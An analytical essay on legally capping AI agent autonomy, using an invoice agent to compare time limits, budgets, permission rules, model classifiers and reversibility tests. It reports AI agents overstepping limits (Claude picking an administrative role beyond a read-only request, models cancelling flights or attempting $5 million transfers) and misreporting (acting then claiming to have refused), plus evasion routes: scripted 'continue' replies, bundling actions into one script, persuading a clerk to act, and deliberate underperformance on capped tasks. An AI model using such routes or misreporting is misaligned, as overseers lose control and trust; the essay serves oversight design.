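Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the new results METR published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Capabilities kept growing exponentially on some tasks, but models remained weaker where the work required judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful.

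Performance in real jobs may be even further from the headline figures. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google report about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). These ratios fall to 33 and 41 when the models match. METR's explanation of its method gives reasons to expect a gap, since the test tasks have clear instructions and success criteria, whereas real work usually depends on other people and on knowledge of the organisation.

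A developer could also train for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR publishes descriptions of its tasks, many of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems, so a company could add similar ones to its training data. The essay warns that developers could inflate their scores this way, but a cap would give them the opposite incentive, to make a model do badly on those tasks without weakening its other abilities.

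### How long agents run in practice

Elapsed time is much easier to measure, at least for a company that runs the whole product. For Claude Code, Anthropic recorded turn duration, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

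It then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday with more tightly defined work in place of hobby projects. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, the same data show a rebound after the release of Opus 4.6. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that user habits and product design mattered as well as model capability.

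A 60-minute cap would have stopped fewer than one turn in a thousand that winter. It would probably stop more now, since Anthropic advertises that auto mode runs nine times as long between interruptions. Some of that increase is presumably due to the definition, because each approval prompt under the old default counted as an interruption, so fewer prompts mean longer runs even when the work is the same. Multiplying the February figures by nine would therefore be wrong.

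Some runs now last for hours, though. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Under a 60-minute cap, someone would have had to check in six times that night, or the agent would have sat idle. The same engineer usually has three or four sessions open at once.

### Why a limit of an hour weakens

Suppose the law lets the invoice agent work for 60 minutes between human inputs. The original agent takes two minutes per invoice, so it handles 30 in that time. The manufacturer then switches to a version that works 2.5 times as fast and runs four copies in parallel. If the work divides evenly, the new agents do 60 × 2.5 × 4 = 600 minutes of the old agent's work between check-ins, which is 300 invoices. The old agent needed more than 33 hours for the month's 1,000 invoices, with 33 check-ins. The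 new ones finish in three hours and 20 minutes, with three check-ins. A rule could add up the minutes of all four copies, but this would correct only for the parallel work, not the speed.

Any question from the agent, however trivial, also ends the turn and restarts the clock. The manufacturer could set its agent to ask "Shall I continue?" every 59 minutes, and the clerk could answer from a phone without opening an invoice. If the rule required only a message from the clerk's account, a script could send it.

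Even a properly enforced one-hour limit leaves an agent enough time to do serious damage. It can send $400,000 to a thief in a single bank transfer. Losses can also build up quickly through repeated actions, as they have with ordinary trading software. On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission put the firm's loss at more than $460 million. The program sent the orders in about 45 minutes, so a 60-minute limit would not have stopped any of them.

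A one-minute limit would interrupt many ordinary programming turns and still leave time for a bank transfer. A time limit can, however, restrict how long a mistake repeats. If an agent processing invoices misreads euros as dollars, an hourly check gives someone a chance to notice after 30 invoices, or after 300 with a faster agent.

### Time limits in driver assistance

Vehicle regulators already limit how long a person may leave a machine unsupervised. UN Regulation No. 79 covers steering, including systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver remains responsible. If the driver lets go of the wheel, a visual warning must appear within 15 seconds and an audible one must start within 30. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system must switch off within 30 seconds of the start of the audible warning.

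Hands on the wheel are only indirect evidence of a driver's attention. UN Regulation No. 171, which came into force in 2024 for more advanced assistance systems, also requires the car to monitor drivers' eyes and warn them after they look away for about five seconds. If the driver stays unresponsive, the car must come to a controlled stop. An agent that reaches its limit also needs a controlled way to stop. It could finish the current invoice and start no others, because stopping halfway might leave a payment sent but not recorded, and the next run would pay it again.

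The EU's rules on driver distraction also account for speed. They require a warning after a driver looks away for six seconds at 20 to 50 km/h, but after 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. A limit on agents could likewise shorten the interval as the agent gets faster. For the new invoice agents, which work ten times as fast in total, the interval would fall from 60 minutes to six.

Tesla's Autopilot long checked that drivers were attentive mainly by detecting a slight turning force on the steering wheel, and some drivers got around this check by hanging weights from the wheel. In 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered the maker of one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it. In 2021 engineers at Consumer Reports used a weighted chain to get a Tesla to drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat.

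In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, because NHTSA had concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The recall used a software update to add more prominent warnings and extra checks. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed its investigation in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. NHTSA also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

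NHTSA immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Cars with the update had continued to crash, owners had to opt in to part of it, and drivers could reverse some of it.

This history is evidence against any time limit that a token signal can satisfy. A script that types "continue" can satisfy a check without anyone paying attention, just as a weight on the wheel can. Cameras are harder to fool, and for the invoice agent the nearest equivalent would be a record of which invoices the clerk opened and for how long. But the car regulators had advantages that an agent's regulator may lack. The carmaker builds the timer into the car, so there is one obvious party to hold responsible, and investigators can examine a crashed car. An agent's timer usually runs in software that the deployer can change.

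### Counting steps, computation or human hours

Limits in other units might remain more effective as agents get faster. The table compares four limits that would each allow the original invoice agent 30 invoices between check-ins.

| Limit between check-ins | Invoices, original agent | Invoices, four faster agents | What weakens the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes of elapsed time | 30 | 300 | Faster models and parallel work |
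| 300 tool calls, shared by all copies | 30 | 30 | Scripts that do many things in one call |
| The computation that 30 invoices need today | 30 | 30 | Models that need less computation |
| Three hours of a clerk's working time | 30 | 30 | Low estimates of how long a clerk would take |

A step budget limits the number of tool calls an agent can make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that, in roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each user prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. A budget of 50 actions would therefore not affect the typical prompt but would stop the longest runs.

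Such a budget, if it were the same for all users, would interrupt experts most often, although they probably need it least. People whom the study's classifier rated as novices at their task set off about five actions per prompt, while those it rated as experts set off about 12. Experts' sessions also succeeded more often, partly because experts could steer the agent when something went wrong.

An agent that can run code can easily get around a step budget. The invoice agent could write a script that pays 300 suppliers and run it with a single tool call. The bank would still receive 300 payments, so a budget is harder to evade if the receiving system counts the actions. The same step budget also allows more work as models improve. METR notes that agents often write in one go a program that a person would build up through many attempts.

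A compute budget limits how much computing an agent may use before someone checks in. The simplest budget is a number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Developers already count tokens for billing. A shared budget covers any number of subagents, but a deployer could still split the work across several accounts, which may be hard to link.

The amount of computation an agent uses is a poor measure of the harm it can do, because an agent can use far more tokens to read a long contract than to order a $400,000 transfer. Computation better reflects how much work people have handed over to agents, so a compute budget is a suitable way to slow delegation, provided that the regulator lowers the budget as models become more efficient.

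Human working time keeps its meaning when a model gets faster. The manufacturer could take the six minutes per invoice from its clerks' old timesheets. For new or varied work, however, the estimates would run into the same difficulties that METR has with long tasks, and a deployer would benefit from setting them low. Human working time therefore seems best suited to routine work for which an outside body sets standard times.

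### What should restart the clock

Whichever unit a rule uses, it has to define what the human must do before the agent may continue. It could require the reviewer to check a share of the work against the original documents, so that review grows with the amount of work.

Suppose the clerk has to check a random tenth of the invoices after each run, at two minutes each. After the faster agents have worked for an hour, the clerk has to check 30 of 300 invoices, which takes another hour. The manufacturer still saves a great deal, since clerks would have needed 30 hours to process all 300. But it can no longer increase the agents' output without paying for more review, which is an advantage if the cap is meant to slow delegation.

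Random checks are good at finding repeated mistakes. If the agents have misread one invoice in ten, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If only one of the 300 invoices is forged, the chance of the sample including it is only 10%, even if the clerk never overlooks anything. The bank will also have made the payment by then. To catch the forgery, someone would have to review every change of bank details before the agent acts on it, no matter how recent the last check was.

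## Limits on which kinds of action an agent may take

A limit on kinds of action might require an agent to refer every change of bank details to a person. This rule covers the first change of the day as well as the hundredth, and it means the same thing however fast the agent works. Programming agents already work under such limits, called permission rules.

Suppose the invoice agent decides to pay a supplier $3,200. The model can only produce a tool call, a line of text with the name of the payment tool, the amount and the account number. Before anything happens, the software around the model looks for a rule that matches the call. If the rule is "allow", the software sends the call to the bank. If it is "deny", the agent receives a refusal and may try something else. If it is "ask", the call waits until a person approves or rejects it. Some calls match several rules, so the software needs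 an order of priority, and the cautious choice is to let "deny" override "allow".

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the default rules of CodeBuddy, a programming agent that Tencent's engineers use. CodeBuddy can read files without approval, but it needs approval to edit files, run commands or make requests to websites. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run commands can be permanent for a given project or command.

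If the manufacturer instead wrote "never change bank details without asking" in the agent's instructions, the limit would depend on the model following them. IMDA recommends enforcing approval in the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass instructions or "forget" them. A rule in the software is also easier to check, because an inspector can send it a test call and see what happens.

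### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

A company can list the permitted actions and refuse everything else, or list the forbidden ones and allow everything else. The choice matters most when something comes up that nobody foresaw. Suppose the manufacturer's bank adds standing orders, which repeat a payment every month, to the service that the agent uses. A list written last year won't include standing orders, so the agent could set one up for a thief if the company lists forbidden actions, whereas the software would refuse if the company lists permitted ones.

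Shajari uses a permitted list, which denies any consequential action outside it, and gives each field of work its own vocabulary of actions. The vocabulary matters as much as the list because, if the manufacturer had a single class called "use the bank", a list that included it would allow the standing order.

Permitted lists also block harmless actions. If a supplier starts sending invoices in a new file format, the agent may need a conversion tool that isn't on the list, and the work stops until someone adds it. But people notice when the work stops, whereas a gap in a forbidden list can stay hidden until money is missing. A permitted list therefore seems the better choice for a legal cap on an agent with a narrow job, such as the invoice agent, which needs perhaps six kinds of action. It is less practical for a programming agent, which may need hundreds, because users will soon tire of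 adding them one at a time.

A company could also send every unforeseen action to a person, though this would mean more approval prompts. IMDA recommends refusing by default when an agent attempts a new action that no approval policy covers, or when the human supervisor can't be reached. For example, if the accounts manager is unreachable on holiday, a payment that needs the manager's approval would wait until they returned.

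Neither kind of list controls what people do at the agent's request. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is barred from an action but allowed to send email, and so persuades a person to take the action for it. If the invoice agent could not edit bank details, it could tell a clerk that a supplier had confirmed its new account and ask the clerk to update the details. Shavit and colleagues suggest confining an agent's contact with the outside world to monitored channels, but that would do little about a message to a colleague the agent writes to every day.

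### Tools that can do almost anything

Each of the invoice agent's tools does one thing, but programming agents do much of their work through a shell, a program that runs typed commands. One such command can start a Python interpreter, which runs any Python code it receives, including code that deletes files, sends email or contacts a bank. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" therefore allows nearly anything, even if other rules forbid the usual commands for deleting files or sending email.

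Rules this broad are common. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some kind of shell command, a share that was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters that in effect did the same. If all three figures are shares of the same users, as the wording suggests, about 1.5% of users had written only narrow shell rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off.

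Anthropic explains that many users set up the broad rules for convenience. Someone who runs Python tests fifty times a day faces fifty nearly identical prompts, and allowing all Python commands is the quickest way to stop them. It is therefore not enough for a regulator to check whether a deployer has permission rules. Nearly half of these users had them, but in most cases the rules restricted very little.

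Rules that match the text of a command have a related weakness, because an agent can join several commands. In an example from IMDA, a CodeBuddy user has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation from a website. A later command begins the same way but then writes an unexpected file. A rule that matched only the beginning would allow both. CodeBuddy can detect the difference and require new approval.

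The difficulty is greatest with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing, since they can do anything a person can do with one. If the invoice agent paid suppliers through the bank's website, its tool calls would be clicks at screen positions, and a click on "Confirm payment" would belong to the same class as a click on "Next page".

One remedy is to replace the general tool with narrow ones. The manufacturer could provide a tool that prepares a payment but can't send it, or one that reads the supplier database but can't write to it. This works well for routine office jobs but badly for programming, because an agent without an interpreter could not test the code it writes.

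Claude Code handles broad rules differently. In auto mode, it ignores any rule that would allow all shell commands or a whole interpreter, so the reviewing model still checks those commands. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force. Claude Code relies on a list to identify rules that are too broad, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". The broad rules also apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

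### Commands and their effects

Even a specific command can be harmless or disastrous depending on the circumstances. Programmers use the command "git push" to upload code to a repository, a shared store for a project's files. This is routine when only the team can read the repository, but if the repository is public, the same command may publish the company's source code. A rule about the command can't distinguish these uploads, but a rule about the effect, such as "no company code may go to a public place", can. The software then has to determine who can read the destination and whose code it is.

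Some of this context is easy to look up. Anthropic now has its reviewing model check whether an upload's destination is public, private or trusted before the upload runs. The invoice agent's software could similarly ask a person before paying any supplier whose account number had changed in the past 30 days. This rule is about an effect, money going to a new place, but applying it takes only a database lookup and no judgement. An inspector could test it as easily as a rule about commands.

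Other effects require judgement. Whether a report is confidential depends on what it contains, and whether the user wanted an action depends on what they said. Anthropic describes an incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and the check blocked it. Granting either role is the same kind of action, and a company may have good reason to grant each of them to somebody. This grant was dangerous because it didn't match the request, and no list of commands could capture that mismatch.

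### Letting a model sort the actions

A classifier based on a language model can make that comparison. According to Anthropic, the instructions for the one in Claude Code include more than twenty plain-language rules for blocking actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, switching off logging, searching for usable passwords, and changing live systems in ways that skip a safety check. Exceptions allow harmless actions that would otherwise match a rule, such as installing software already listed among the project's requirements. The company using the agent can edit the rules and exceptions and specify which websites, storage and repositories it trusts. For each action, the classifier checks the rules, then the exceptions, then what the user asked for.

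The classifier's instructions are to judge an action by what it would do, whatever the command looks like. It has to assess any code that the agent writes to a file and then runs, and treat several commands joined together as one action. This catches much of what permission rules miss when the agent uses an interpreter, because a permission rule can check only that Python will run a file, while the classifier can consider what the agent put in it. A script that somebody else left on the computer is harder to judge, because the original design doesn't show the classifier the contents of files that the agent reads.

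The classifier misses fewer attacks when it has more context. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work to find out which ones the classifier missed. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The figure includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the classifier also caught about half of the previously missed attacks in a set that Anthropic never saw.

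In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, so it may be a good safeguard. But it would make a poor legal definition, because its answer can change with small differences in its instructions. With a list, a company can work out in advance whether an action is allowed, and an inspector who applies the list to the company's logs should reach the same answer.

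Anthropic's classifier checks actions with a fast filter, followed by a slower review. Both stages receive the same rules and the same record of the session, and only their final instruction differs. According to Anthropic, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by its staff, but the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The verdict therefore changed for about 8% of ordinary actions, although the rules and the facts stayed the same. If a law treated the classifier's verdict as final, a software update could make a lawful action unlawful.

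Lawmakers could define the forbidden effect and let companies choose how to prevent it, but in practice an outcome rule like this tends to become a test of whether the company was diligent.

Combining fixed rules with models seems more promising. IMDA prefers fixed rules in the system, especially for higher-risk actions, but accepts that models may work better where fixed rules can't easily define the risk, as with harmful content. For the invoice agent, fixed rules could cover payments and bank details, while a classifier checks emails to suppliers for confidential information.

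Claude Code's auto mode already has a few categories of action that its classifier should never approve, however clearly the user asks. One is sending a company's code or passwords to an outside party. Companies can add others. A user who still wants the action has to run the command personally or switch out of auto mode, which lets the agent do it. A legal prohibition would have to hold in every mode.

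### How public documents draw the classes

In the OpenAI white paper, Shavit and colleagues give only a few examples of actions that need special treatment. They suggest requiring a user's approval for large, irreversible financial transactions, and say it may be prudent never to let agents control weapons. They leave open whether legal contracts should always require approval too.

IMDA's framework suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create liability, and for irreversible actions, which it says include permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments. It also suggests approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median, and for anything users specify themselves. Software can easily recognise a payment, but determining whether an action creates liability may require a lawyer.

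A case study in the same framework describes how Dayos, a business software company, used such criteria to sort requests to its IT department into classes. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets and requests for access. For another 30%, such as repairs to connections between systems, the agent proposes a solution and an engineer approves it. The agent does not work on the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

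Which of these classes an action falls into depends heavily on how it is labeled. Granting a request for access often means changing someone's permissions, so the same change could fall into the first class or the last. The agent also sorts incoming requests itself, so it might put a misleadingly worded request in the wrong class before any limit applies.

Three Chinese government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued guidelines on AI agents on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make autonomously, though the user keeps the final say even over these. The guidelines give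 no examples of actions in any of the three classes, so a company can't yet tell from them whether its agent may, for example, pay a bill.

An earlier industry standard, the China Software Industry Association's *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent* (2025), rules out operations that affect a user's property or personal safety. Examples include payments and transfers, share trading, password changes, electronic signatures, emptying the recycle bin and unlocking a door. The standard also lists sensitive actions that an agent may take if it shows the user a reminder and lets the user stop it at any time. These include sending email, placing an order without paying for it, and reading the user's files.

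The ban on payments may not last. In August 2026 the Payment and Clearing Association of China published requirements for members that offer payments by agents, according to Yicai Global's *China's Payment, Clearing Association Issues Pact to Prevent Risks From Agentic Payments*. The association would have no reason to set such requirements if agents were never allowed to make payments.

Other Chinese proposals classify operations by how a human takes part. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an internet draft by engineers at China Mobile, proposes one approval per batch or session for low-risk operations, a separate approval for each medium-risk operation, and user takeover for high-risk operations. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that a proposed standard on how agents process data would go further for automated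 high-risk operations and require "mandatory human dual verification where necessary". The words "where necessary" leave considerable discretion to whoever applies the standard. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that work on a mandatory national standard has begun, so binding rules may follow.

### The invoice agent under two schemes

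The Singaporean framework and the Chinese industry standard are specific enough to try out on the manufacturer's agent. The Chinese standard covers agents that run on phones, computers and wearable devices and work with other companies' apps, so it applies to an agent in an accounts office only by analogy.

| Action | IMDA | China Software Industry Association |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice and look up the order | No approval | Allowed with a reminder and a way to stop |
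| Change a supplier's postal address | Approval if the company treats the record as sensitive | Not listed |
| Change a supplier's bank account | Approval | Not listed |
| Email a supplier about a discrepancy | Approval | Allowed with a reminder and a way to stop |
| Pay the invoice | Approval | Not allowed |

The Singaporean guidance is stricter about email and the Chinese standard about payments, but the most important difference is in how they treat changes to a supplier's bank details. Suppose a thief sends a forged email with new bank details. Under the Chinese lists, the agent could update the supplier's record, and a clerk relying on that record would then send the payment to the thief. The standard's general ban on operations that affect property might cover the update, but the manufacturer could argue that editing a record doesn't move any money. Under the Singaporean guidance, the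 update would need approval as a change to sensitive data, and the approver could phone the supplier first.

The Singaporean list has a different weakness, which is that "payment" is too broad a class to separate a routine bill from a ruinous one. Taken literally, the list would require the accounts manager to approve all 1,000 monthly payments and every email to a supplier, and the manager would soon be approving them without reading them. IMDA does not insist on this, and elsewhere its framework describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount.

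The Chinese ban looks better suited to slowing the handover of work, because it would require a person to make payments however reliable the agent became. But it might preserve very little of the clerk's job, since the agent could still read the invoice, find the order, settle the discrepancy and fill in the payment form, leaving the clerk only to submit it.

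## Limits based on whether an action can be undone

A class such as "payment" includes both paying a duplicate bill that an honest supplier will refund and transferring money to a thief. These differ in whether the manufacturer can get its money back, and a cap could be based on that difference. The agent could then take any action that someone can undo, and a person would decide on the rest.

Whether someone can undo an action depends on who tries, how long they have and how much they will spend. A usable definition has to state all of these: an action is reversible if a named person or firm can restore an equivalent state within time T, at a cost of at most C, with a probability of at least p.

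Suppose the invoice agent makes four mistakes. It deletes a file, which the IT department can restore from a backup within a day for $50 of staff time. It emails 200 suppliers the wrong due date, which a clerk can correct by phone in two days for $600. It pays an honest supplier twice, and the refund takes three days and $20 of paperwork. It posts an access key for the order system on a public website, and engineers need a day and $2,000 to replace the key everywhere.

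| Mistake | T = 1 hour, C = $100 | T = 1 week, C = $100 | T = 1 week, C = $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted file | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| Wrong date sent to 200 suppliers | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible |
| Duplicate payment | Irreversible | Reversible | Reversible |
| Leaked access key | Irreversible | Irreversible | Reversible |

The last row also depends on what "equivalent" means. A new key locks out anyone who copied the old one, but they still know what was in the orders they have already read, and no amount of time or money can change that.

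*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was saved in full, the party acting already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change. The paper sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if a further step, at a known and limited cost, leads to a state close enough to accept. Under the paper's suggested policy, an agent may take restorable actions and report them afterwards, but must never take irreversible ones by itself.

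Researchers disagree even about whether sending an email can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi class a message to an outsider as irreversible, because deleting it later doesn't remove what the reader learned. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class it as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Safin and Balta treat it as reversible in one public office, where an agent forwards incoming documents to the responsible department and staff there can correct a misdirected one. Each label makes sense in its own example, but a law that referred only to "irreversible actions" would leave the manufacturer unsure whether its agent may write to suppliers.

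### Measures from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for results, have tried to measure reversibility mathematically. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent that carries a box across a room to avoid breaking a vase, without anyone having to list vases among the things to avoid. They define how reachable state y is from state x as:

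R(x; y) = max<sub>π</sub> E[γ<sup>N</sup>]

Here π is a way of choosing actions, N is the number of steps from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, R is the best achievable probability of ever reaching y, much like p in the definition above. A smaller γ gives slow routes less weight, which serves roughly the same purpose as T.

The simplest penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline state), where the baseline is the state the agent is compared with. But this penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose relative reachability, the average loss of reachability across all possible states. With three vases, each whole or broken, there are eight states, all reachable at the start. After the agent breaks one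 vase, it can reach only four, so with γ at 1 the penalty is 0.5. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 0.875. By the same calculation, breaking all of a hundred vases gets a penalty just under 1, less than twice the penalty for breaking the first, so the penalty grows with the damage but not in proportion to it.

The baseline against which an agent's effects are measured can also encourage bad behavior. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant has a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer eats it, because eating is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would otherwise have broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids both problems, but it misses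 delayed effects unless the software also predicts what would follow from each choice.

An auditor of the invoice agent would face a similar choice. If the auditor compared today's supplier database with the one from the agent's first day, they would attribute the clerks' edits to the agent. If they checked only the immediate effect of each step, they would miss a standing order to a thief until the first payment left the account.

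These calculations need a model of every state and every route between them, which is feasible in a small simulated world but not in an accounts office. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility from experience instead. They define an action's degree of reversibility as the probability of returning to the earlier state within K steps. To approximate it, they train a model to predict which of two recorded events came first. If whole vases always come before broken ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. An agent can then reject actions whose estimated reversibility is too low.

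*Learning to Undo* (2025) objects that a fixed time window misses slower ways to undo an action, and that a single threshold needs retuning for each environment. Office records would add another problem, since events can always occur in the same order simply because nobody wanted to reverse them. Clerks may file thousands of invoices without ever unfiling one, even though unfiling one would take seconds.

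### Software that pairs actions with an undo step

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *GoEX* that people check an agent's work after its code runs, because code is hard to understand beforehand. Their software combines an undo feature with damage confinement, which limits how much harm an action could do. For the invoice agent, the undo feature could restore a supplier's old address. Emails can't be unsent, but confinement could reduce the risk by letting the agent email only suppliers already in the database.

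*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to have a way to undo an action before taking it. Before each tool call that would change something, the software looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse it. A human expert has scored the possible reversals in advance. An exact reversal scores the expert's full confidence weight, a partial one scores less depending on how much it fails to restore, and an action with no reversal scores zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the original call if that score is below 0.8. For example, if an expert gives cancelling an order a weight of 0.9 and puts the loss from the cancellation fee at 0.3, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63, so the agent may not place the order.

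Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on shop tasks. The scores measure whether the agent did its job, not how much harm the refusals prevented.

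A likely reason for the losses is that customers often want actions that can't be undone. Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A cap that referred these actions to a person would probably lose less useful work than one that refused them, but Kang and colleagues report comparative results only for refusal.

### How common irreversible actions are

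The amount of work such referrals would create depends on how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls for risk and autonomy, and 0.8% of them appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

At that rate, a task of 1,000 calls would contain eight irreversible ones on average (0.008 × 1,000). If the calls were independent, the chance of at least one irreversible call would be about 99.97% (1 − 0.992<sup>1,000</sup>) for that task and 55% for a task of 100 calls.

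Real calls are unlikely to be independent, because some jobs consist largely of irreversible actions and others have none. If a tenth of all 1,000-call tasks accounted for every irreversible call, those tasks would average 80 each and the rest would have none, but the overall average would still be eight. The invoice agent would probably be in the first group. It makes about ten calls per invoice, including one payment, so at least 10% of its calls are irreversible if payments count as irreversible.

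The 0.8% is also uncertain. Like the risk scores, it rests on Claude's judgement and may include simulated actions. Claude judged each call on its own, so it could not detect harm that built up over a session. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their files, and the sample gives extra weight to jobs with long runs of file edits. The share could well be higher in other kinds of work.

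Waghmare and Sufi's results suggest a much heavier burden on reviewers. They applied their classes to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, mostly simulated office and customer service work. Asking a person before any action classed as compensable or worse would have produced approval prompts for 1,904 of 8,761 calls (22%). This policy covers more than irreversible actions, so the two figures don't contradict each other. A reviewer might read eight prompts per thousand calls with some care, but 217 would bring back the fatigue that Anthropic measured in its testers.

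Whichever figure is closer, the agent can still do any amount of work that can be undone. A limit based on reversibility is therefore meant to prevent harm, and would do little to slow the delegation of work to agents.

### Whether agents recognise when to stop

An agent may not stop by itself before doing something irreversible. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should do one task in each pair. The other task differs in one detail that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as missing information or conflicting records. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks they should have done but held back in only 59% of those they shouldn't have done.

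About half the tasks involved changing something, while the rest asked only for information. The models correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved a change and 61.8% of those that asked for information, so they were no more careful when their actions had consequences. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have refused.

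Newer models may do better, but general progress doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues found that later Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were worse at it, even though they were better at completing tasks. The test also doesn't require models to identify which actions are irreversible, so a model might know that a cancellation is final and cancel anyway. The result for a deployer is the same whether or not the model knew, so the limit has to be in software that the agent doesn't control.

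### How reversible steps add up

That software can't rely on a fixed list of reversible actions. Deleting a backup is reversible while the original exists, and deleting the original is reversible while the backup exists, so a list that allows both would let an agent destroy the data in two steps. The software would have to check for a working backup just before each deletion. Similarly, Waghmare and Sufi's scheme can count an edit to a private file as restorable if the system first confirms that it has saved the old version.

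Errors that are easy to undo one at a time can also become hard to undo as they accumulate. If a clerk needs five minutes to correct a supplier's record, correcting 1,000 bad edits takes 83 hours. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and the agent has been garbling addresses for 40, some of the correct addresses may be gone. One remedy is to make the agent stop once undoing everything it has done since the last check would take eight hours, which in this example means after 96 edits. Unlike a limit on elapsed time, this one would stop a faster agent sooner.

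Undoing a mistake can also destroy other people's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it later, and the software restored the saved copy. This erased the later work in all eight tests. A method that compared the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the file alone when they were on the same line. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent acted, so a check that compared only those two states would have passed.

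Backups can't undo a leak. An agent that has read a confidential price list can send the prices out of the company in a request to a website, although neither step appears to change anything. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats any call that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible once the agent has read data in that session. In recordings of attacks on agents, the software would have asked for approval in all 29 cases where they could identify the harmful action. Requiring approval only for changes would have covered 18. Treating web visits as possible leaks accounted for the entire difference and added only nine prompts across the 1,209 harmless runs.

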